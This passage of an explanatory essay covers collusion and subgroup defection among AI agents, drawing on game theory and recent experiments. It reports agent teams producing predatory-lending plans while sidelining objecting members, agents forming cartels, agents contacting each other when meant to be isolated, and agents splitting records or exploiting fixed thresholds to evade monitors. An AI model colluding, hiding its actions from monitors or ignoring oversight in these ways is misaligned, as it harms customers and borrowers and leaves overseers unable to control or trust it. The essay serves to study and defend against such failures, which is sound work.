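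Larger groups may be harder to hold together, too. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) examined what happens when users can switch between agents with selfish and collective instructions. In groups of 64, selfish agents came to dominate in every game. In groups of four, collective agents remained common in a public-goods game and in a game about a shared resource. Large groups in history had laws, taxes and police to deal with this problem, and making agents more skilled doesn't create those institutions.

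### Favouring the safer skills

Later work in the field has focused more on choosing which skills to develop. In a talk announced in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022), Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued for "differential progress", which means prioritizing skills that reliably improve social welfare over those that are just as useful for manipulation or threats. The forum post *Cooperative AI* replies to the worry that such research is dangerous by noting that others are developing these capabilities anyway. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a benchmark based on the board game Diplomacy, still leaves unclear how to build cooperative skill without enabling AI systems to collude against their human overseers.

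Dafoe and colleagues suggested some skills that might be safer. An agent can ignore a conversation that doesn't benefit it, so skill at ordinary talk may favour cooperation over coercion. Contracts that bind several parties may also be safer than one party's power to commit itself to a threat. But these features protect only the people in the conversation or the contract. Customers who never see the emails between sellers can't protect themselves by ignoring them, and a cartel is itself an agreement that binds several parties.

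A system's skills also don't determine how it will use them. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* separates what a system can do from what it tends to do, and notes that a tendency such as punitiveness can help or hurt depending on context. Reprisals sustained the trench truces, but punishing a whole group for one member's mistake destroyed cooperation in Montrey and Shultz's simulation. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, models with similar starting abilities played a repeated dilemma in which later agents could inherit successful strategies. Claude agents cooperated 80 to 90% of the time across generations, while Gemini agents often fell below 60%.

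*Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a companion call for research from the Cooperative AI Foundation, covers which capabilities have a good or bad effect on balance and how unequal abilities affect cooperation. Both questions bear directly on the hypothesis.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that cooperation should be treated as the process by which a society settles on good stable outcomes and avoids bad ones, rather than as a skill. This process can include competition between individuals. They imagine competing reservation systems that make phantom bookings for their users, and restaurants that overbook in response. Each system does its job, but people go hungry while tables sit empty. Because making every system better at its task could make the result worse, they want developers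 to test AI systems against others that adapt, and to design rules and institutions along with the systems.

Cahyono's experiment supports their emphasis on institutions. His agents almost entirely stopped approving faulty work once they could send complete logs, although nobody had made them more skilled or honest. But skill still matters, since agents have to read the logs and find the faults.

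## How to analyse a system for defection by subgroups and protect it

Better rules only help if they cover the groups that could profit from breaking them. Anyone who runs a team, a market or a network can look for those groups by asking five questions in order:

1. Who can act together? Members may share a private channel, an employer, an underlying model or a history of favours.
2. What could they gain? Compare what they earn now with what they would earn if they changed their behaviour together while everyone else carried on as before.
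3. What would outsiders lose? If they would lose nothing, the group may deserve encouragement.
4. What would be visible, and to whom? Somebody has to notice a defection before anybody can respond to it.
5. What would change the incentives, and how much useful cooperation would it prevent?

### A game that any pair can break

Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, describes a game in which no individual has a reason to misbehave but every pair does. Each player chooses 0 or 1. With ten players, the payoffs are:

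| Players who choose 1 | Each of them gets | Everyone else gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 10 |
| One | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Three or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If everyone chooses 0, a player who switches alone reduces their own payoff from 1 to 0, so everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium. But any of the 45 possible pairs can double its payoff by switching together, which reduces the group's total from 10 to 4. The pair gains 2 without giving anything up, and the other eight players lose 8. This is subgroup defection because the pair gains while the group as a whole loses (2 > 0 > −6).

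Game theorists have defined several stricter kinds of equilibrium that take groups into account:

- In a strong equilibrium, which Robert Aumann defined in 1959, no group of any size can change its choices together so that all its members gain.
- In a coalition-proof equilibrium, which Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston defined in 1987, no group can gain through an agreement that would hold. An agreement doesn't hold if some of its members could gain by breaking it in turn, through a further agreement that would itself hold.
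- A k-resilient equilibrium withstands groups of up to k players. A Nash equilibrium is 1-resilient.

Everyone choosing 0 is not 2-resilient, so it is not a strong equilibrium. It is not coalition-proof either, because the pair's agreement holds, since a member who went back to 0 would drop from 2 to 0.

The first two definitions give different results in the token game with fines. Having everyone use the common account wasn't a strong equilibrium, because group A's members could gain by moving together. But it was coalition-proof, because each of them would gain more by staying while the others moved.

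The right definition therefore depends on who the members are. Coalition-proofness may be enough for strangers who can't enforce a promise. Friends who trust one another, or copies of a model that always choose alike, can carry out agreements that strangers couldn't, so a system that contains them needs something closer to a strong equilibrium.

### Players who do something unexpected

None of these definitions covers players who make mistakes, break down or want something unusual. In 2006, Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern added one that does. They call an arrangement t-immune if nobody who follows it is worse off when up to t others deviate from it for any reason. An arrangement that is both k-resilient and t-immune is (k, t)-robust.

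A system can have one property without the other. In another of Halpern's examples, a group of people bargain, and each gets 2 if they all stay. If some leave, they get 1 each and those who stay get 0. No group can gain by leaving, so the arrangement is resilient to groups of every size. But it isn't even 1-immune, because if one confused person leaves, everyone else gets 0 instead of 2.

Many games have no (k, t)-robust equilibrium, although a trusted mediator can sometimes create one. Abraham and colleagues showed that players can always replace the mediator by talking among themselves if there are more than 3k + 3t of them, so ten players are enough to withstand two colluders and one faulty player. Four players can achieve nearly the same result if they have cryptography and a reliable way to verify who sent each message.

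### How many groups there are to check

Twenty agents can form 1,048,555 subgroups of two or more, counting the full team (2²⁰ − 20 − 1). If each agent has only one alternative to what it is supposed to do, all the members of a subgroup can deviate together in only one way. Testing this joint deviation for every subgroup, at one test per second, takes 12 days. If each agent has two alternatives, there are about 3.5 billion joint deviations, and testing them at the same rate takes 110 years.

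*Gamu Blue* (2024) presents free software that computes resilience, immunity and several related properties, but the software requires a game with known payoffs. In most real systems someone has to estimate the payoffs first, so reducing the number of groups is more useful.

One way to reduce the number of subgroups to test is to limit their size. Twenty agents form 1,330 pairs and trios, which take 22 minutes to test at one per second. If the agents are interchangeable, only the size of a subgroup matters, so 19 tests, one for each size, cover every subgroup.

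Another way is to check only the groups that already exist. Caskurlu, Ekici and Kizilkaya (2020), in *On Singleton Congestion Games with Resilience Against Collusion*, studied games in which each player picks the least crowded resource open to them. They proved that these games always have an outcome that withstands deviations by individuals, by all the players together, and by any group in a division fixed in advance. For twenty agents in five departments, that means checking each agent, each department and the whole group, or 26 checks in total.

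Colluders may ignore the organisation chart. OpenAI's agents found one another when they were supposed to be working in isolation. It therefore makes sense to start with existing teams and then add groups that share a channel or a model. Groups with a member who controls something the others need are also worth checking early, because the hospital coalitions in *Colosseum* usually succeeded when they included the supply agent.

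### What collusion does to everyone else

In a congestion game, a road or a computer becomes slower as more people use it. *The effect of collusion in congestion games* (Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler, 2006) introduced the price of collusion, a measure of the total harm from collusion in these games. *Strategic decentralization in binary choice composite congestion games* (2015) defines it as the total cost in the worst equilibrium after players form coalitions, divided by the total cost in the worst equilibrium without coalitions. A value above 1 means that collusion can make the system worse.

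The original definition assumes so many players that no single one affects the outcome, but sixteen drivers are enough to show the idea. Eight of them work for one delivery firm. A trip on the main road takes as many minutes as there are cars on it.

In the first town, the firm also has a private road with the same rule. If every driver picks the road that is quickest for them, the firm's eight drivers take the private road, the others take the main road, and everyone needs 8 minutes. The firm can reduce its drivers' average time by sending two of them onto the main road. Its other six then need only 6 minutes, but everyone on the main road needs 10.

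In the second town, the alternative is a long public road that always takes 16 minutes. Drivers who each choose the fastest route for themselves can all end up on the main road, which then also takes 16 minutes. If the firm sends four of its drivers the long way, the main road takes only 12 minutes.

| | Firm's average | Other drivers | Total minutes | Price of collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town, no coordination | 8 | 8 | 128 | |
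| First town, firm coordinates | 7 | 10 | 136 | 1.06 |
| Second town, no coordination | 16 | 16 | 256 | |
| Second town, firm coordinates | 14 | 12 | 208 | 0.81 |

In both towns, the firm minimises its own drivers' total time. In the first, this is defection against the other drivers, but in the second it helps them more than it helps the firm. A rule against coordination would therefore be right for the first town but would do harm in the second.

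Collusion is useful in other games too. *The Quality of Equilibria for Set Packing Games* (2017) derives a formula for how much better the best outcome can be than an equilibrium in which groups of k players coordinate. If players always choose their best option, the factor is 1 + (n − k)/(n − 1) for n players. With ten players, the best outcome can be twice as good as the equilibrium when they all act alone, about 1.9 times as good when pairs coordinate, and no better when all ten coordinate.

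*Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012) reports much the same for systems that use an artificial currency, such as coupons that a group of parents use to pay each other for babysitting. Someone with no coupons can't ask for a babysitter, so friends who pool their coupons can go out more often. They also babysit less, which leaves more paid work for everyone else. But if the system already has almost too many coupons, pooling can make everyone feel so rich that nobody wants to babysit. Kash and colleagues suggest that a loan scheme could provide many of the same benefits without collusion.

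### Why testing agents one at a time isn't enough

Developers usually test AI agents individually, but a test of one agent can't show what a group will do. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic compared single agents with teams running on the same model. They gave both the same 12 tasks, in which the most profitable solution was unethical. Ten of the tasks were to write business proposals for situations where US federal agencies had penalised real companies, and two were to write software.

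With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better at the business goal but worse on ethics. The researchers mostly measured ethics by how well a proposal fitted Anthropic's published principles for Claude. One task was to help a bank earn more from consumer loans. According to Shen and colleagues, a single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory lending. A team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically.

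Single agents refused more often, but these refusals explained only about 22% of the difference in ethics on the business proposals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also scored the teams' work as less ethical, at 0.38 on average compared with 0.72 for the single agents' work.

The transcripts suggest two causes. Agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, did that job without considering the whole plan. Other agents objected, but their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so a refusal only removed one member from the team, whereas it would have ended the work of a single agent.

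Testing a single agent can understate the risk that a team will carry out a harmful request. If a model refuses the request 90% of the time, a test of one agent would suggest a 10% risk. But in a team of ten where one willing member is enough for the work to go ahead, it goes ahead 65% of the time if the agents decide independently. The true figure would probably be lower, because copies of a model often decide alike, but the test would still suggest only 10%.

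The gains would have gone to the bank rather than the agents, and the bank's borrowers would have lost. The difference also depended on the model. With Opus 4.5, it almost vanished for the proposals and for one software task (a system for treating hospital patients), but stayed the same for the other (a news recommender). Shen and colleagues found no such consistent difference in the two OpenAI models they tested. Better training of individual agents can evidently help, but only testing teams could have shown which tasks it would fix.

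Groups can also become harder to control than their members. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) study agents that can act immediately, wait for a human to approve the action, or switch themselves off. They call an agent corrigible if it ranks waiting at least as high as the other two options. An agent that is unsure what the human wants has good reason to wait, because the human will probably stop it from doing harm.

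An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues gives the example of two countries whose AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. These are the payoffs to one system:

| | Other system acts | Other system waits | Other system is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Waits for approval | 2 | 6 | 5 |

Each system prefers to wait when tested with the other switched off (5 > 4), so it passes the test. But if it expects the other to act, it does better by acting too (3 > 2). Both waiting and both acting are Nash equilibria, but each system gets only 3 if both act, compared with 6 if both wait. If neither system switches itself off, acting becomes the better choice once a system thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act.

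This example shows how separate safety tests can miss a joint failure, even without collusion. Agrawal and colleagues also prove that individual corrigibility is enough in a two-agent model where the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. The human can then judge each action separately, so one agent's choice doesn't affect whether the other should wait. The guarantee can fail when the actions help or obstruct each other.

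A group test should therefore use the complete team, with the channels, memory and rewards it will have in deployment. It could compare the team's regret with and without a private channel, and include a member instructed to recruit others. Because Chen's agents copied their peers, the test should also show the agents a record of others cheating.

### What would be visible

Testers can read everything, but the members of a working system often see very little. In the ten-player game, an outsider who gets 0 can't tell from that alone whether a pair has defected or one player has chosen 1 by mistake.

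The difference matters if the game repeats. The eight outsiders could respond to a defection by all choosing 1 for the next two rounds, which would give everyone 0. Each member of the pair would have gained 1 and then lost 2, so the threat could deter them. But the outsiders would also respond this way to an honest mistake, and the group would needlessly lose another 20 points.

Records don't always reveal defection by a subgroup. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), a study of simulated governments run by AI agents, notes that agents with different roles can collude, shift blame and split up records so that no single action looks wrong. A monitor therefore has to compare what several agents did over time. Researchers are also trying to detect collusion from models' internal activations, the numerical patterns inside a model as it works.

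False alarms are a problem for any monitor because most pairs of agents are innocent. Twenty agents form 190 pairs. Suppose two of those pairs collude, and a monitor catches 90% of colluding pairs but also flags 5% of innocent ones. On average it will flag about eleven pairs, about nine of them innocent. If the operator separates every flagged pair, most of the pairs it separates will be innocent.

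### Making defection unprofitable

The people who run a system can change its rewards only if they control them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, shared systems with agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. An organisation can act alone only in the first kind. In an open market it can refuse to deal with certain agents, but it can't fine them.

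Where fines are possible, they have to be large enough to deter groups. In the token game, the fine for using a group account has to grow with the number of group A's members who move their tokens together:

| Members of A who move 10 tokens each | Each earns before fines | Gain over 30 | Fine per token that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 2/3 | 1 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 33 1/3 | 3 1/3 | 1/3 |
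| 3 | 35 | 5 | 1/2 |

A fine just above 1/6 stops every individual from defecting, but stopping the whole group takes a fine three times as large. The larger fine also applies to group projects that would take nothing from the common account, so it discourages a greater amount of harmless cooperation.

The fruit farm's bonus is still the best evidence that changing rewards can help, though it left the slowest pickers with less help and less work. Paying people to be honest can be expensive, as in Tirole's model. Removing a bad reward costs less but may come too late, as Cahyono found with two of his three models.

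### Public rules with automatic penalties

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether enforced rules could break up cartels between AI agents. Each agent ran one of two firms in a market with two products, and decided how much of each to make. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but both saw the same record of past quantities, prices and profits.

We can calculate the harm from the numbers reported for an earlier version of this market. Each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the cheaper product is different for each firm. A product's price is 100 minus half the total quantity of it. If the firms compete, both make both products, the prices are about 63, and each firm earns 1,444 per round. If each makes only its cheaper product, prices rise to 70 and each can earn 1,800. Together the firms gain 711 per round and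 their customers lose 889, so the market as a whole is worse off.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave some of the firms a written ban on collusion. Others operated under a governance graph, a public document that sets out each firm's possible standings and what will change them. A firm starts as active and can be warned, fined or suspended, but it can regain its standing after any of these penalties. One program checks the published quantities for signs of collusion, and another applies the penalties and records them in a log that nobody can alter.

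The researchers ran each version 90 times, with three models and every pairing of them:

| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |
| Average level of collusion (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference, and agents running on GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. The governance graph reduced collusion in every pairing, but it had to keep intervening. It issued 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or penalty.

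By the researchers' condition, a penalty deters collusion if its probability times its size is at least as large as the extra profit from colluding. In the example, a colluding firm gains an extra 356 per round. The lowest fine was 35% of a round's profit, or 630, so it deters a firm that expects to pay it at least 56% of the time. The highest fine was the whole profit, so a 20% chance of paying it is enough.

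The result is probably the strongest evidence so far for enforced rules among AI agents, but the test favoured them because the researchers measured collusion by the same two features the program looked for, concentration and specialisation. Firms might learn to keep prices high in a way that neither the program nor the researchers' measure would detect. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could exploit fixed thresholds. Profits did fall by 16%, which suggests a real change, although the fines account for some of the fall.

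The rules could also prevent a sensible division of labour. When the firms in the example compete, each makes about 27 units of a product that its rival could make for 10 less per unit, which wastes 533 per round in total. Customers would do best if each firm specialised and still charged a low price, but a monitor that treats specialisation as suspicious would discourage this arrangement too.

### Rewarding those who report

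Competition authorities often spare the first cartel member to confess. To see why this can work, suppose two firms each gain 10 from a cartel. The authority has a 10% chance of discovering it on its own and would fine each firm 40. The first to report pays nothing, and if both report, each has an even chance of being first.

| | Partner stays silent | Partner reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 6 | −30 |
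| Reports | 10 | −10 |

Each firm does better by reporting, whatever its partner does. Leniency puts the colluders in a prisoner's dilemma in which betraying a partner helps everyone else. Leniency is less effective against a cartel whose members expect it to last, because a firm that reports gains 4 now but gives up 6 in every later round.

Leniency could also fail against copies of one model. If both agents always choose alike, they either both stay silent or both report, and staying silent has the higher payoff (6 versus −10). There is little evidence yet on how language-model agents respond to leniency. The DeepMind whistleblowers reported cheats without any reward, so having someone read and act on reports may matter more than rewarding them.

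Leniency can damage useful cooperation if agents stop sharing unfinished work because they fear a colleague will report it. It also gives agents a reason to invent accusations, so the authority should spare only those who bring evidence it can check.

### Approved channels

Approved channels give agents less reason to build secret ones. DeepMind's experiment had such channels but no penalties while it ran, and the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had penalties but no conversation between the firms. Neither experiment shows how well approved channels work when combined with penalties.

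The main drawback of this remedy is the time it takes. People have to read the messages or pay for software that does, and agents may have to wait for an answer before they continue. A channel that everyone can read also spreads bad ideas as easily as good ones, as the library of fake proofs did. Restricting who can read it would slow the spread of both.

### Mixing the members of a team

A manager could try to prevent collusion by combining agents that are unlikely to agree. Using models from different companies doesn't seem to be enough. Without rules, mixed pairs in the market experiment averaged 3.2 on the collusion scale and same-model pairs averaged 3.0. Replacing a colluder with a different model didn't stop collusion from returning in Cahyono's experiment either.

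What a new member does matters more than which company made it. The agents that Luo and colleagues trained to insist on evidence could block collusion because the collusion needed their approval. In Shen and colleagues' teams, the objectors had no such power, and the others carried on without them. Adding a person or a more careful model to a team therefore offers little protection if the other members can leave them out.

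Giving every member a veto would solve that problem, but it would also stop some good work. If each of five members independently objects to 2% of sound proposals, the team will reject almost 10% of them. Giving a veto to only one well-chosen member would block fewer sound proposals, though it makes that member the obvious one to recruit or deceive. Changing the members regularly would make lasting alliances harder to form, but the team would lose people and agents who have learned to work well together.
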